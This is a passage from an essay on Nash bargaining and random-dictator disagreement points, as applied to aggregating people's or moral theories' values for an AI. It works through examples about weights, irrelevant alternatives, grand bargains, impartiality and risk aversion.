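A compromise is much more fragile when the parties have unequal weights. Suppose Ana's weight is 60 per cent. The draw is now worth 60 to her, so the new method gives her a gain of only 10 over the draw, while Ben gains 30. Her exponent is also larger. To test whether the new method still wins, suppose a little of the land is left wild. Each percentage point left wild adds 0.3 to Ana's gain and takes 0.7 from Ben's. We divide each change by that party's gain over the draw and multiply by the party's weight. The result is 0.6 × 0.3 ÷ 10, or 0.018, for Ana and 0.4 × 0.7 ÷ 30, or about 0.009, for Ben. Ana's figure is larger, so the Nash solution leaves some land wild.

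The same comparison gives the whole range of weights for which the new method wins. From the worst-outcomes point, both parties' gains are 70 whatever their weights, so the two sides balance when 0.3p = 0.7(1 − p), or p = 0.7. By symmetry the new method wins for any weight between 0.3 and 0.7, as Greaves and Cotton-Barratt state. From the random-dictator point, Ana's gain is 70 − 100p and Ben's is 100p − 30. The balance then requires

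0.3p ÷ (70 − 100p) = 0.7(1 − p) ÷ (100p − 30)

which simplifies to 0.4p² − 1.1p + 0.49 = 0. The relevant solution is p ≈ 0.559. The new method therefore wins only if Ana's weight is between about 0.44 and 0.56.

Most of this narrowing comes from the baseline. If the weights affected only the draw and the two exponents were equal, the range would be 0.42 to 0.58. The table separates the two effects. Each cell gives Ana's utility, then Ben's. The column for exponents alone uses the worst-outcomes point as its baseline.

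| Ana's weight | The lottery itself | Weights in exponents only | Weights in draw only | Weights in both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50, 50 | 70, 70 | 70, 70 | 70, 70 |
| 60% | 60, 40 | 70, 70 | 71, 67 | 74, 61 |
| 80% | 80, 20 | 80, 47 | 86, 33 | 89, 25 |
| 90% | 90, 10 | 90, 23 | 93, 17 | 95, 11 |

In the row for 80 per cent, bargaining starts from (80, 20). Ana could get at most 91.4 if Ben stayed at 20, and Ben could get at most 46.7 if Ana stayed at 80. Where the frontier is straight, the weighted Nash solution gives each party a fraction of its largest possible gain equal to its weight. Ana therefore gains 80 per cent of 11.4 and ends with 89.1, and Ben gains 20 per cent of 26.7 and ends with 25.3. About 64 per cent of the land stays wild, and the rest goes to the new method. Measuring gains from the worst-outcomes point instead leaves a third of the land wild.

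Ben gets 25 from the random-dictator point and 47 from the worst-outcomes point, but whether the lower figure is unfair to him depends on whether Ana is entitled to her chance in the lottery. From the worst-outcomes point, Ana gets 80, the same as the lottery would have given her, so Ben receives the entire benefit of the new method. From the random-dictator point, they both gain from it. Someone who thinks Ana is entitled to an 80 per cent chance of getting her way will prefer the second division, while someone who regards that chance only as a device for calculation has less reason to.

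When a very small party faces one large bloc, counting the weights twice leaves the small party almost nothing to gain from bargaining. If Ben's weight is 1 per cent, his chance in the draw is worth 1. He gets 2.3 with weights only in the exponents, 1.7 with weights only in the draw, and 1.01 with weights in both. Ana starts so close to her favourite that she has little to gain by cooperating, and her exponent lets her take nearly all of the improvement. In this example, Ben's gain over the lottery shrinks with the square of his weight. That wouldn't happen if Ana's 99 per cent were split among many parties who disagreed with each other too, since each of them would have a lot to gain.

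Kaczmarek and colleagues use equal exponents and say in a note that the difference from the weighted version is unimportant for their purposes. It does matter to Ben, who gets 33 with equal exponents and 25 with weighted ones in the row for 80 per cent. But equal exponents make the result depend on how the parties are counted. If someone describes Ana's side as two identical parties with 40 per cent each, the draw is the same, but her side now contributes two factors to the product and Ben falls from 33 to 29. With weighted exponents, Ben gets 25 under either description.

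There is also an argument for using the same weights in the disagreement point and in the division of the surplus. *A theory of agreements in the shadow of conflict* (Esteban and Sákovics, 2008) criticises standard theory for not linking the parties' power in the two. In its example, two siblings have ten euros to divide. In a legal dispute, seven euros would go on costs, the stronger sibling would get two and the weaker would get one. The symmetric Nash solution splits the seven euros saved equally, so the siblings end with 5.5 and 4.5. Esteban and Sákovics instead suppose that the siblings first secure the two euros and one euro they could expect from a dispute, then quarrel over the remaining seven. The stronger sibling would again get twice as much as the weaker. Repeating this step until nothing is left to fight over gives 6.67 and 3.33.

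Their procedure can be applied to the lottery. With weights of 80 and 20 per cent, Ana and Ben first secure what the draw is worth to them, (80, 20). They then hold a second draw, with the same odds, over the outcomes that leave neither of them below this point. If Ana wins, she takes 91.4 and leaves Ben at 20. If Ben wins, he takes 46.7 and leaves Ana at 80. The second draw is worth 89.1 to Ana and 25.3 to Ben, which is the Nash solution with the weights in both the disagreement point and the Nash product. So in this case, the apparent double counting of the weights is equivalent to holding the lottery twice.

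This is only partial support, however. Esteban and Sákovics insist that the disagreement outcome describes a real conflict and that the modeller is not free to choose it. A sibling with a better lawyer has that advantage in every round. Ana's 80 per cent, by contrast, is stipulated, and the programmer could use it for the draw without using it again to divide the surplus.

### An unchosen option that changes the result

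With equal weights again, the parties have agreed to use the new method everywhere, which is worth 70 to each. Suppose the AI then discovers that an invasive weed would have overrun any land left wild. This seems irrelevant, because nobody was planning to leave any land wild.

But Ana's favourite outcome is now the new method. If she wins the draw, both parties get 70. If Ben wins, he farms everything, so Ana gets 0 and he gets 100. The random-dictator point therefore moves from (50, 50) to (35, 85). The only remaining options are the new method, ordinary farming, and mixtures of the two. These lie on a straight line, so Ana and Ben are in pure conflict again, and the solution is the random-dictator point. The AI tosses a coin between the new method and ordinary farming, or uses each on half the land. Ana's utility falls from 70 to 35, and Ben's rises from 70 to 85.

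Most of the movement in the baseline is on Ben's side. Ana's expected payoff from the draw drops by 15, since winning is now worth 70 to her instead of 100. Ben's rises by 35, because he no longer risks getting nothing if she wins. Dropping an option that would have been terrible for him improves his bargaining position, even though there was no prospect of anyone choosing it. (If Ana's favourite had been terrible for Ben because she wished him harm, the same arithmetic would have rewarded her for it.)

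This violates the independence of irrelevant alternatives, one of Nash's four axioms, but it doesn't contradict Nash's theorem. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt state the axiom for two problems with the same disagreement point. If the point stays at (50, 50) after the wild land is removed, Nash bargaining still chooses the new method, with gains of 20 and 20. The combined rule violates the axiom because it recalculates the disagreement point for each new list of options before maximising the product.

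The worst-outcomes point has the same problem. Once wild land is off the list, Ana's worst outcome is still 0, but Ben's is 70. From (0, 70), the Nash solution is again (35, 85). Only an outside baseline, such as the world with the AI switched off, avoids the problem altogether.

Greaves and Cotton-Barratt regard the axiom as open to question. They cite Luce and Raiffa's suggestion that the best result a player could hope for shapes what the player aspires to, and so may properly affect the bargain. On this view, Ana's claim to 70 rested partly on the possibility of getting 100, and she has less to bargain with once that possibility is gone. This is a reasonable description of a real negotiation, where losing a good alternative weakens a player's position. It is less convincing for a calculated bargain, because Ana's alternative was a win in a draw that nobody would hold.

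They find it much harder to give up a weaker condition, that adding or removing options should make no difference if the Pareto frontier stays the same. The random-dictator point meets this condition, setting aside ties for first place, because an option that is worse for everyone than some other option is nobody's favourite. In the grant-maker's case, the vegan leaflets rank first on the all-animals theory and the cash transfers rank first on the humans-only theory. With equal credences, the random-dictator point is (15, 5), whether or not the options include experimenting on rats. The Nash solution is a lottery that funds the disease eradication with 78 per cent probability and the leaflets otherwise. It is worth about 16.1 on the all-animals theory and 7 on the humans-only theory.

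So the programmer can ignore options that everyone would reject, but has to be right about each party's favourite outcome, even if bargaining would never select it. A program that wrongly listed wild land as possible would give Ana 70 instead of 35. The favourites are also likely to be the outcomes that an AI has the least information about, since they lie at the extremes of what it could do.

### One grand bargain or many small ones

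So far each bargain has covered a single question. An AI that acts on people's values would face many questions, and the results depend on whether the parties settle them together or one at a time.

Greaves and Cotton-Barratt show this with an example in which Jenny has two unrelated choices to make. She can kill one person or let two die. She can also give a million dollars either to reducing the risk of human extinction or to helping homeless people. She has equal credence in total utilitarianism and in a common-sense morality. Utilitarianism slightly favors killing the one, but gives far more weight to the money going to extinction risk. Common-sense morality slightly favors helping homeless people, but gives far more weight to not killing. The table gives the utilitarian score first.

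| | Kill one | Let two die |
|---|---|---|
| **Reduce extinction risk** | 10, −10 | 9, 9 |
| **Help homeless people** | −9, −9 | −10, 10 |

If Jenny treats this as one decision with four options, the obvious compromise is to follow each theory on the question where its stakes are higher, which gives both theories a score of 9. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt measure gains from the worst-outcomes point on the frontier, (−10, −10). The compromise gives each theory a gain of 19, and the product of the gains is 361, the highest available.

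The random-dictator point leads to the same choice. The best option under the utilitarian theory is to kill one and reduce extinction risk, which scores 10 on that theory and −10 on common-sense morality. The best option under common-sense morality is to let two die and help homeless people, which scores −10 and 10. A coin toss between them has an expected score of 0 on each theory. Measured from (0, 0), the compromise's scores of 9 and 9 have a product of 81. Moving a tenth of the way towards the utilitarian option would give scores of 9.1 and 7.1, with a product of about 65, and moving towards the other option lowers the product in the same way. The compromise scores so highly on both theories that it is still chosen when their credences are quite unequal. The random-dictator point again narrows the range, to credences between about 20 and 80 per cent in either theory, compared with 5 and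 95 per cent from the worst-outcomes point.

Now suppose Jenny takes the two questions separately. Each has two options, and the theories disagree about both, so each question is a pure conflict. Jenny tosses one coin to decide whether to kill and another to decide where to send the money. The four combinations are equally likely, so the utilitarian theory's expected score is (10 + 9 − 9 − 10) ÷ 4 = 0. Common-sense morality's expected score is also 0. Bargaining over each question separately therefore leaves both theories at the random-dictator point of the grand bargain, with no gain from bargaining. Starting from the worst-outcomes point gives the same result, because each separate question still ends in a coin toss.

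This result doesn't depend on Jenny's numbers. If two parties disagree on every one of a series of two-way choices, and their utilities add up across the choices, bargaining over each choice separately always returns the lottery. Because a single question contains no information about how much it matters to a party compared with other questions, the parties can use that information only by trading one question against another.

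Plant (2022), in *Wheeling and dealing*, makes a similar point about a choice between meat and salad. You have 40 per cent credence in the view that eating meat is seriously wrong, and 60 per cent in the view that it is permissible. You would enjoy the meat slightly more. A lottery gives you the salad only 40 per cent of the time, and Plant finds this unappealing because the lottery ignores the stakes. Plant suggests that the two views could make a deal over time. You would always order the salad, and in return the more permissive view would decide something else later, such as how much charity work you do.

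Greaves and Cotton-Barratt count this dependence on how one groups the questions among the main drawbacks of Nash bargaining. They accept that the largest bargain, covering everything the agent will ever decide, is the most fundamental one. But no one can carry it out, and they think a usable theory should give roughly the same answers when applied to smaller pieces. Maximising expected choiceworthiness does this if the theories treat the questions as separable. If the numbers in Jenny's table are comparable across theories, she maximises expected choiceworthiness by letting the two die and reducing extinction risk, whether she considers the questions together or apart. Unlike Nash bargaining, though, this method requires that the numbers be comparable across theories.

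Kaczmarek and colleagues reply that there is a natural place to draw the line. A theory of this kind is meant to guide someone who is deciding what to do, so the options should be the plans that the person can decide on at the time. Jenny can easily decide on any of the four combinations, so she should treat them as one choice. She can't decide now on a complete plan for the rest of her life, so the largest bargain is not a real option for her.

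That answer works less well as a limit on a very capable AI. The more an AI can plan at once, the larger the bargain it has to compute under this principle, and a system that could settle on a policy for every foreseeable situation would be close to the bargain that Greaves and Cotton-Barratt call impractical. A larger bargain would benefit the parties by giving them more chances to trade, but it would also make the answer to each question depend on unrelated questions. For example, under the bargain Jenny should let the two people die if she has a million dollars to give away, but toss a coin over whether to kill the one if she doesn't.

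## Is an equal chance of ruling an impartial starting point?

Whether an AI settles its questions in one bargain or in many, the parties start from what they could expect if a lottery put one of them in charge. The natural defence of this starting point is that everyone has the same chance of ruling, but the bargaining formula uses what that chance is worth to each party, which can differ a great deal.

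### One ticket each

If Ana and Ben swapped preferences, they would also swap disagreement payoffs, because the formula doesn't depend on their names. Economists call this property anonymity. It rules out giving better odds to the programmers, or to the citizens of one country. Salamanca, in *Conditional Random Dictatorship and the Value of a Bayesian Cooperative Game*, treats equal odds as a form of procedural justice. Each person has the same chance to choose the outcome, so nobody has to agree beforehand on what a fair outcome is.

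Random dictatorship also doesn't require anyone to judge who cares most, since a view with a weight of 1 per cent has a 1 per cent chance of winning. Newberry and Ord point out that a theory's power in their parliament depends only on its number of delegates, so it can't gain influence by implying that more decisions are high-stakes. If someone maximises expected choiceworthiness, by contrast, a view on which accidentally killing an insect is as bad as killing a person could dominate her decisions even if she thinks it almost certainly false.

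The draw also gives everyone an equal chance of ruling, regardless of what they owned or controlled before the AI existed. A baseline of the world with the AI switched off would preserve existing advantages in wealth and power, as markets do. *Weighted Utilitarianism, Edgeworth, and the Market* describes a competitive market as maximising a weighted sum of utilities on the principle of "one dollar one vote".

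This removes protections as well as privileges. Salamanca's own lottery is conditional, meaning the winner can demand only what the others would accept rather than go without a deal. Suppose a seller has an object that is worth nothing to her and $10 to the only buyer. If she wins the draw, she charges $10. If he wins, he pays nothing. Neither can leave the other worse off than without a trade. The random-dictator point has no such limit, so a winner can take a billionaire's fortune or a tenant's home if the winner's ideal world doesn't include it.

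### Myerson's axiom

The conditional draw appears in standard bargaining theory. In *Two-Person Bargaining Problems with Incomplete Information*, Myerson (1984) extended the Nash solution to cases where a bargainer may know things the other does not, such as when only the seller knows the quality of the goods. The extended solutions form the smallest set that satisfies three axioms, one of which is a random-dictatorship axiom.

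Salamanca, whose theory builds on Myerson's, shows how the idea works when neither side has private information. An equal draw between the seller's price of $10 and the buyer's price of $0 is worth $5 to each. No other arrangement is better for both, so the fair solution is to trade at $5. If the seller must pay a 60 per cent tax on anything she receives above $5, a price of $10 leaves her with only $7, so the draw is worth $3.50 to her and still $5 to the buyer. Trading at $5 would be better for her and no worse for him. Salamanca finds the fair price by going back to the problem without the tax, where the answer was $5. The tax only makes some other options worse, so by the independence of irrelevant alternatives the answer is still $5. The ordinary Nash solution, with no trade as the disagreement point, is also $5.

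If we use the draw as the disagreement point instead, the seller's gain is the price minus $3.50, and the buyer's is $5 minus the price. The product of these gains is largest at $4.25. The seller therefore gets 75 cents less than she would have at $5, because of a tax that she would not pay at either price.

Myerson's axiom therefore supports the random-dictator point less than the axiom's name suggests. In this line of work, the random draw identifies the fair outcome in simple cases where drawing lots wastes nothing, and other axioms extend the answer to harder cases. The bargainers' fallback is still what they would have without a deal.

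### What the tickets are worth

Equal chances of ruling gave Ana, Ben and Cleo disagreement payoffs of 40, 60 and 50, but payoffs can differ much more than this. Suppose A and B are religious communities with similar ideas of a good society, and C is a community with a very different one. Each has a one-in-three chance of ruling, and each community's utilities run from 0 to 1.

| Party | A's ideal world | B's ideal world | C's ideal world | Disagreement payoff |
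|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0.8 | 0 | 0.60 |
| B | 0.8 | 1 | 0 | 0.60 |
| C | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.33 |

If these three worlds and lotteries among them are the only options, no party can gain unless another loses, so the bargain stays at these payoffs. Now suppose the AI can also create compromise worlds, which can divide a total utility of 2.1 among the parties in any way that gives nobody more than 0.9. The Nash solution then gives all three the same gain. Their disagreement payoffs add up to about 1.53, which leaves 0.57 to share, or 0.19 each. A and B therefore end with 0.79 each, and C ends with 0.52. If all three had started at 0, they would each have ended with 0.7.

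C does worse because failure would cost C more. Without a deal, A has two chances in three of living in a world it likes very much, while C has two chances in three of living in a world it finds worthless. In a real negotiation, C would be the one most anxious to settle. (How anxious would also depend on C's attitude to risk.)

A programmer could equalize the three payoffs at 0.47 by giving C about 47 per cent of the tickets and A and B about 26 per cent each. But then the chances of ruling would be unequal, and C would have the best chance because it is the hardest to please.

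The complaint that C starts lower also depends on the scales. If C's utilities ran from 0.4 to 1 instead of from 0 to 1, C's disagreement payoff would be 0.6, like the others', and the Nash solution would be the same world. We can say that C is behind only if we assume that the worst of these worlds is as bad for C as it is for A, and that the best is as good. Karni and Weymark (2024), in *Impartiality and relative utilitarianism*, compare people on 0-to-1 scales and say that this is a normative judgement. It treats everyone as if they had the same capacity for well-being, even if they don't. A defender of the draw can dismiss C's complaint by refusing to make that judgement. But without some comparison of this kind, she can claim only that the draw gives the parties equal chances of ruling.

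### Luck or credit

Suppose we do accept the 0-to-1 scales. Is it unfair that A and B end up ahead?

Their advantage looks like luck if we consider where it comes from. Suppose A's own wishes stayed the same, but B's beliefs changed so that B's ideal world became worthless to A. A's disagreement payoff would fall from 0.6 to 0.33, and with the same compromise worlds available, A would end with 0.61 instead of 0.79.

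On the other hand, there is a case for giving credit to parties whose values are compatible. One world can almost satisfy both A and B, whereas C's ideal satisfies only C. If C were still entitled to do as well as the others, A and B would have to give up a great deal for a party that accommodates neither of them, and anyone could improve their position by becoming harder to please.

The trouble with this defence is that a party's disagreement payoff depends on how much it likes the other parties' ideal worlds, not on how much they like its own. If B comes to want a world with no place for A, B's ideal becomes worthless to A. B's disagreement payoff stays at 0.6, because A's ideal is still worth 0.8 to B, and B's final payoff rises from 0.79 to 0.88.

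A party with generous ideals can do very badly. Suppose there are no compromise worlds and C's ideal world is worth 0.8 to both A and B, while their ideals are still worth nothing to C. Everybody would then get at least 0.8 in C's world. The disagreement payoffs are now about 0.87 for A and B and 0.33 for C. Choosing C's world for certain would lower A's and B's payoffs by 0.07 each and raise C's by 0.67. But Nash bargaining can't leave anyone below the disagreement point, so it can't choose C's world for certain. No outcome improves on the draw for everyone, so C's world keeps its one-in-three chance. If we measured gains from a disaster worth 0 to all three, the Nash solution would choose C's world for certain.

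C's generosity improves what A and B can expect without a deal, so a deal has to offer them more. If the aim was to reward values that others can accept, the random-dictator point does nearly the opposite.

### Are all dictatorships equally bad?

We could also defend equal treatment by comparing the possible dictatorships. Segal (2000), in *Let's agree that all dictatorships are equally bad*, considers how a society should divide its resources. The key axiom is that people agree it is equally bad to always give everything to one person, whoever that person is. Together with Segal's other axioms, this implies that the best policy maximises a weighted sum of utilities, where each person's weight is the inverse of the highest utility they could get from all the resources. This is equivalent to scaling each person's utility from 0 to 1 and adding up the results, a rule known as relative utilitarianism.

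Pivato (2007), in *Twofold Optimality of the Relative Utilitarian Bargaining Solution*, adapts the argument to bargaining, with an arbitrator and two parties. The utilities are (1, 0) if the first party is dictator and (0, 1) if the second is. The arbitrator thinks these outcomes are equally bad. If her preferences also obey the usual rules for lotteries, she must think every lottery between the two dictatorships is equally bad too.

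Compromise X is worth 0.9 to the first party and 0.5 to the second, and compromise Y is worth 0.7 to each. A coin toss between X and the second party's dictatorship has expected utilities of (0.45, 0.75). So does a coin toss between Y and a lottery that makes the first party dictator with a probability of 20 per cent and the second with 80 per cent. The arbitrator is indifferent between the dictatorship and the lottery over dictatorships. If she preferred X to Y, she would therefore have to prefer the first coin toss to the second, although both give each party the same expected utility. So she can't prefer X, and by the same reasoning she can't prefer Y. X and Y have the same total utility, 1.4. Pivato's theorem is based on the same idea but concerns rules for all bargaining problems at once.

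The premise doesn't lead to an equal draw, although it sounds like an argument for one. From the random-dictator point of (0.5, 0.5), Nash bargaining ranks Y above X, because X gives the second party no gain. A bigger problem is that Pivato's arbitrator considers a coin toss between two dictators exactly as bad as a dictator chosen in advance. Someone who thinks the toss is fairer has to reject the rule about lotteries, which is essential to the argument. They can still believe that all dictatorships are equally bad, but they can't use Pivato's theorem to support the random-dictator point.

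I also doubt the premise itself once a dictator controls a powerful AI.

In Pivato's version, a dictator takes all the gains and leaves everyone else at the status quo. These dictators are easy to treat alike because none of them helps or harms anyone else. In the table above, however, A's rule is worth 0.8 to B, while C's rule is worth nothing to anyone but C, and it is hard to see why an impartial observer should consider the two equally bad. The utilities sum to 1.8 in A's or B's ideal world and 1 in C's. Relative utilitarianism would therefore choose A's or B's world and leave C with nothing, while the draw gives C a one-in-three chance of ruling.

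Segal has each member of society accept the axiom that all dictatorships are equally bad. Pivato finds this unrealistic because even great champions of equality tend to feel that their own dictatorship would be "not quite as evil" as someone else's, and so has a neutral arbitrator accept the axiom instead. If the bargain were computed, the programmer would have to act as that arbitrator while also having a chance of being chosen as dictator.

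### Who is in the draw?

Equal chances require a decision about who or what counts as a participant. Suppose Ana and her sister both want wild land, and a third person wants farming. A draw among the three people and a draw between the two value systems both treat their participants equally, but wild land wins with a probability of two thirds in the first and one half in the second.

Whether the bargain is between value systems or among people also affects its outcome. If the farming method worth 70 to everyone is available, a bargain between two equally weighted value systems leads to its use on all the land, and Ben gets 70. In a bargain among three people, the sisters get about 79 each and Ben gets 48.

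The draw between value systems, which somemight prefer because an ideal doesn't become any better when more people hold it, requires us to count value systems. If Ana likes forests and her sister likes meadows, do they have one value system or two? If they have two, Ben's chance is one in three again. Newberry and Ord describe a similar problem for the rule of following whichever moral theory you think most probable. Suppose you have 90 per cent credence in utilitarianism, spread evenly over ten versions, and 10 per cent in egoism. Each version of utilitarianism then has only 9 per cent, so under this rule you should follow egoism. Their parliament avoids the problem because 90 utilitarian delegates have the same number of votes whether we call them one group or ten.

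If the draw gave one ticket to each theory instead of each person, a theory's chance of winning would depend on how we count theories. With only egoism and utilitarianism in the draw, egoism would have one chance in two if utilitarianism counted as a single theory, and one in eleven if ten versions of it counted separately. Weighting each value system by the number of people who hold it would be equivalent to a draw among people.

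Counting people is easier, though someone still has to decide which people to count. Yudkowsky's proposal covers the humans alive at the time, and Arbital gives a practical reason for including all of them. Alice might want the AI to follow her values and not Bob's, but she can give Carol, Dennis and Evelyn little reason to agree unless her values happen to be closer to theirs than Bob's are. Including everyone is the obvious option they can all agree on. This is a good reason for people who have a say to give each other a chance of ruling, but not for them to include anyone who has no say, such as animals or people not yet born.

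Beings with no chance of ruling count only to the extent that those with a chance care about them. If none of those people care how farmers treat hens, two worlds that differ only in the treatment of hens have the same Nash product. If Ana cares, better treatment for hens raises her utility, but caring about them gives her no extra bargaining weight, so she may have to accept less wild land in return.

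A draw among the staff of one AI company would also give every participant an equal chance, but everyone else would depend on the staff's kindness. Few people outside the company would call that impartial. Whether it is equally wrong to leave out chickens depends on whether their interests matter in their own right. The draw can't be used to settle that question, because the programmer has to choose the participants first. If chickens were included, someone would have to work out what a chicken's ideal world is, and with one ticket each, chickens would hold most of the tickets because they outnumber people.

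### When one party wins everything

Even with the right participants, an equal chance beforehand may not be enough for impartiality if the winner then rules over everybody else. Arbital's page gives the example of two people who ask for juice when you can bring only one kind, and there is no kind they both like. It suggests finding a juice that one of them likes and the other finds so-so, and using a coin toss or something similar to decide who gets their preference. The toss seems fair partly because the loser still gets something drinkable. In the three-party example, if C wins, A and B get a world worth nothing to them, and C has as much power over them as if C had seized it.

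Fair odds are easier to accept when people face them many times. Pivato imagines someone who expects a long series of bargains in which she is equally likely to be landlord or tenant, employer or employee. She can judge a rule by its average result, because her good and bad luck will even out. Among rules that don't depend on how each person's utility is scaled, she would choose relative utilitarianism. With a single draw for control of an AI, the losers have no later draws to offset their loss.

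The usual reply would be that the draw takes place only if the parties fail to reach a bargain. A disagreement point doesn't have to be good, or even tolerable, because it is meant to give everyone a reason to compromise.

This reply works only where a compromise exists. If the three ideal worlds are the only options, the AI may have to hold the draw. Where compromises do exist, the reply addresses the fear of being ruled but not C's other complaint, which is that C still ends with 0.52 instead of 0.7 because of what A and B would have done with power they will never have. A programmer who thinks this is unfair could still promise every party at least what the draw is worth to it, while measuring gains from a different starting point.

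## Does the baseline favour parties that tolerate risk?

The draw gives each party a small chance of deciding everything. Some parties would swap that chance for a modest certain share, while others would insist on much more. A bargain that promises all parties at least what the draw is worth to them must therefore give more to those who would insist on more. As a result, parties with equal chances can end up with very unequal shares because their attitudes to risk differ.

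### What a ticket is worth

In the earlier examples, Ana and Ben each valued land in proportion to its area. Suppose instead that n parties must divide one unit of a resource, and each wants it for a separate project. Some have linear utility, so a share x is worth x to them. Someone who wants as many happy lives as possible might have linear utility, since the last galaxy could hold as many as the first. The others have square-root utility, so a share x is worth √x. For them, a quarter of the resource is half as good as all of it, and a hundredth is a tenth as good. They might want safety and comfort for a community, and a small share would give them much of what they want.

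Each party has a one-in-n chance of taking everything and otherwise gets nothing. If each party's utility runs from 0 to 1, its disagreement payoff is 1/n. A party's certainty equivalent is the sure amount of the resource that it values exactly as much as this lottery. For a linear party this is 1/n. For a square-root party it is the share c for which √c = 1/n, so c = 1/n². With two parties, the linear one would want at least half the resource to give up the lottery, and the square-root one would accept a quarter. With ten parties, the figures are a tenth and a hundredth.

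No party can end up below the disagreement point, so a linear party always gets at least an equal share on average. The square-root parties as a group can do no better than equal division, and they could get little more than 1/n² each.

### A penalty from any baseline

A cautious party can be at a disadvantage even when the disagreement point involves no random draw. Kıbrıs (2008), in *Cooperative Game Theoretical Approaches to Negotiation and Group Decision*, gives an example in which the European Union and a candidate country negotiate over a tariff between 0 and 1. The country wants it high, the Union wants it low, and failing to agree is worth 0 to both. If both have linear utility, the Nash solution is a tariff of ½. If the country has square-root utility instead, the tariff falls to ⅓, so the Union gets two thirds of what was at stake. If both have square-root utility, the tariff returns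 to ½, because a cautious party loses out only to a less cautious one.

A property of the Nash solution helps to explain this. With equal weights, the ratio of a party's gain over its disagreement payoff to its marginal utility is the same for every party. Marginal utility is the utility a party would get from a little more of the resource. If the ratios differed, moving a little of the resource to the party with the lower ratio would raise the product of the parties' gains.

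If the baseline is nothing, a linear party with a share x has a gain of x and a marginal utility of 1, so its gain divided by its marginal utility is x. A square-root party with a share y has a gain of √y and a marginal utility of 1/(2√y), so its ratio is 2y. The two ratios are equal when x = 2y, so each linear party gets twice as much as each square-root party, however many there are of each.

### The same parties, starting from the draw

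From the random-dictator point, the linear party's figure is x − 1/n and the square-root party's is 2√y × (√y − 1/n). Suppose half the parties are of each kind. One linear and one square-root party then have 2/n to share between them. If we write √y as q/n, setting the two figures equal gives

3q² − 2q = n, so q = (1 + √(1 + 3n))/3

Each square-root party gets q²/n², and each linear party gets 2/n minus that.

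For two parties, q is about 1.215, and the linear party gets a share of 0.631 while the other gets 0.369. The product of the gains is 0.01408 at this division, and it falls to 0.0137 if the linear party gets either 0.61 or 0.65. No lottery over divisions can do better, because neither kind of party prefers a gamble to getting its average for certain.

The table shows how the result changes with the number of parties. The second and third columns give the total certainty equivalents for each half of the group.

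| Parties | Draw's sure value to the linear half | Draw's sure value to the square-root half | Linear half gets | Square-root half gets | Ratio of shares |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 25% | 63% | 37% | 1.7 |
| 4 | 50% | 12.5% | 71% | 29% | 2.4 |
| 10 | 50% | 5% | 76% | 24% | 3.2 |
| 100 | 50% | 0.5% | 81% | 19% | 4.3 |
| No limit | 50% | 0% | 83% | 17% | 5 |

With a baseline of nothing, the ratio is 2 in every row. The draw is therefore slightly better for the cautious party than this baseline when there are two parties, and worse when there are four or more.

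In a very large group, the linear parties' tickets are together worth half the resource, and the square-root parties' tickets are worth almost nothing. The other half is shared two to one in the linear parties' favour, as it would be from a baseline of nothing, which brings their total to ½ + ⅓, or five sixths. With only two parties, one of each kind, the linear party's ticket is still worth half, but the square-root party's is worth a quarter. That first quarter matters most to the square-root party, and its utility curve is much straighter from there on, so the remaining quarter splits almost evenly. The linear party gets 0.131 of the resource and the square-root party gets 0.119.

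The limit of 5 depends on the two kinds being equally common. One linear party among 99 square-root parties gets 2.8 times as much as each of them. But one square-root party among 99 linear parties gets about 0.02 per cent of the resource, while each of the others gets just over 1 per cent. The linear parties need 99 per cent between them just to match the value of their tickets, but the square-root party's ticket is worth only 0.01 per cent to it. With a baseline of nothing, the square-root party would get half as much as each of the others.

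The penalty grows with n only because each winner keeps everything. Suppose that, in the ten-party case, the five square-root parties had promised to share equally if any of them won. Each would then have an even chance of a fifth of the resource, instead of a one-in-ten chance of all of it. This would raise the certainty equivalent from 1 to 5 per cent of the resource and reduce the ratio of final shares from 3.2 to 1.7, as in the two-party case. With this arrangement, the ratio would stay at 1.7 for any number of parties. The large penalties therefore apply mainly to people who would each keep the whole future for themselves rather than share it with others like them.

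### When nobody minds the gamble

If every party is linear or risk-loving, there is nothing to bargain over. A risk-loving party prefers a gamble to getting its average outcome for certain. With a utility of x², for example, half the resource is only a quarter as good as all of it. On a scale from 0 to 1, a share x is worth at most x to a linear or risk-loving party. Since the shares add up to at most 1, so do the utilities, and a lottery over divisions can't raise the total above 1. The draw gives each of n parties an expected utility of 1/n, which adds up to 1, so no party can gain unless another loses, and the Nash solution is the draw itself.

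Parties with linear utility value an equal division as much as the draw, so a programmer can choose the division instead. With risk-loving parties, the AI would have to hold the draw, because every sure division is worse than the draw for at least one of them. Volij and Winter (2002), in *On risk aversion and bargaining outcomes*, point out that two risk-lovers dividing a dollar get a coin toss for the whole dollar even from a baseline of nothing, however much either of them loves risk.

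Risk aversion puts a party at a disadvantage only when a sure compromise is possible, so attitudes to risk also stop mattering when the resource can't be divided. De Clippel (2009) notes in *Axiomatic Bargaining on Economic Environments with Lotteries* that if the only possible outcomes are that one party gets a fixed prize, the other does, or neither does, each party can only want a higher probability of its own prize.

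A risk-lover and a cautious party can also have nothing to bargain over. In one of de Clippel's examples, two people divide up to $4 in whole dollars. The risk-lover's utility for m dollars is m²/4, and the cautious person's utilities for 0 to 4 dollars are 0, 1.75, 3, 3.75 and 4. Their utilities add up to 4 however they split the $4. A coin toss for the whole $4 is worth 2 to each, so no agreement is better for both. They get the same utilities from a lottery with an 80 per cent chance of $3 for the risk-lover and $1 for the other, and a 20 per cent chance of $2 each. This lottery gives the risk-lover $2.80 on average, whereas two people whose utility equals the dollars they receive would have the same possible pairs of utilities and could reach 2 each by taking $2 each.

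### What economists have proved

The standard result, from Kihlstrom, Roth and Schmeidler (1981), is that a bargainer does better against the more risk-averse of two possible opponents. Gómez (2003), in *Bargaining and Incentive Compatibility*, credits Nielsen with extending it to more than two parties. The result applies to agreements that involve no risk, such as a division of money, with a fixed fallback.

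If the agreement is a gamble, the conclusion can reverse. In *Risk Aversion and Nash's Solution for Bargaining Games with Risky Outcomes*, Roth and Rothblum (1982) considered agreements that might leave a player worse off than no deal, where the fallback is certain. The more risk-averse that player is, the better the terms must be to make the risk worth taking. In *Prudence in Bargaining*, White similarly finds that a risk-averse player typically receives more when their payoff from the agreement becomes risky. In *Risk Aversion in the Nash Bargaining Problem with Risky Outcomes*, Zilcha, Zhou and Safra (1990) considered the case in which the fallback is risky too, where the standard result can also fail.

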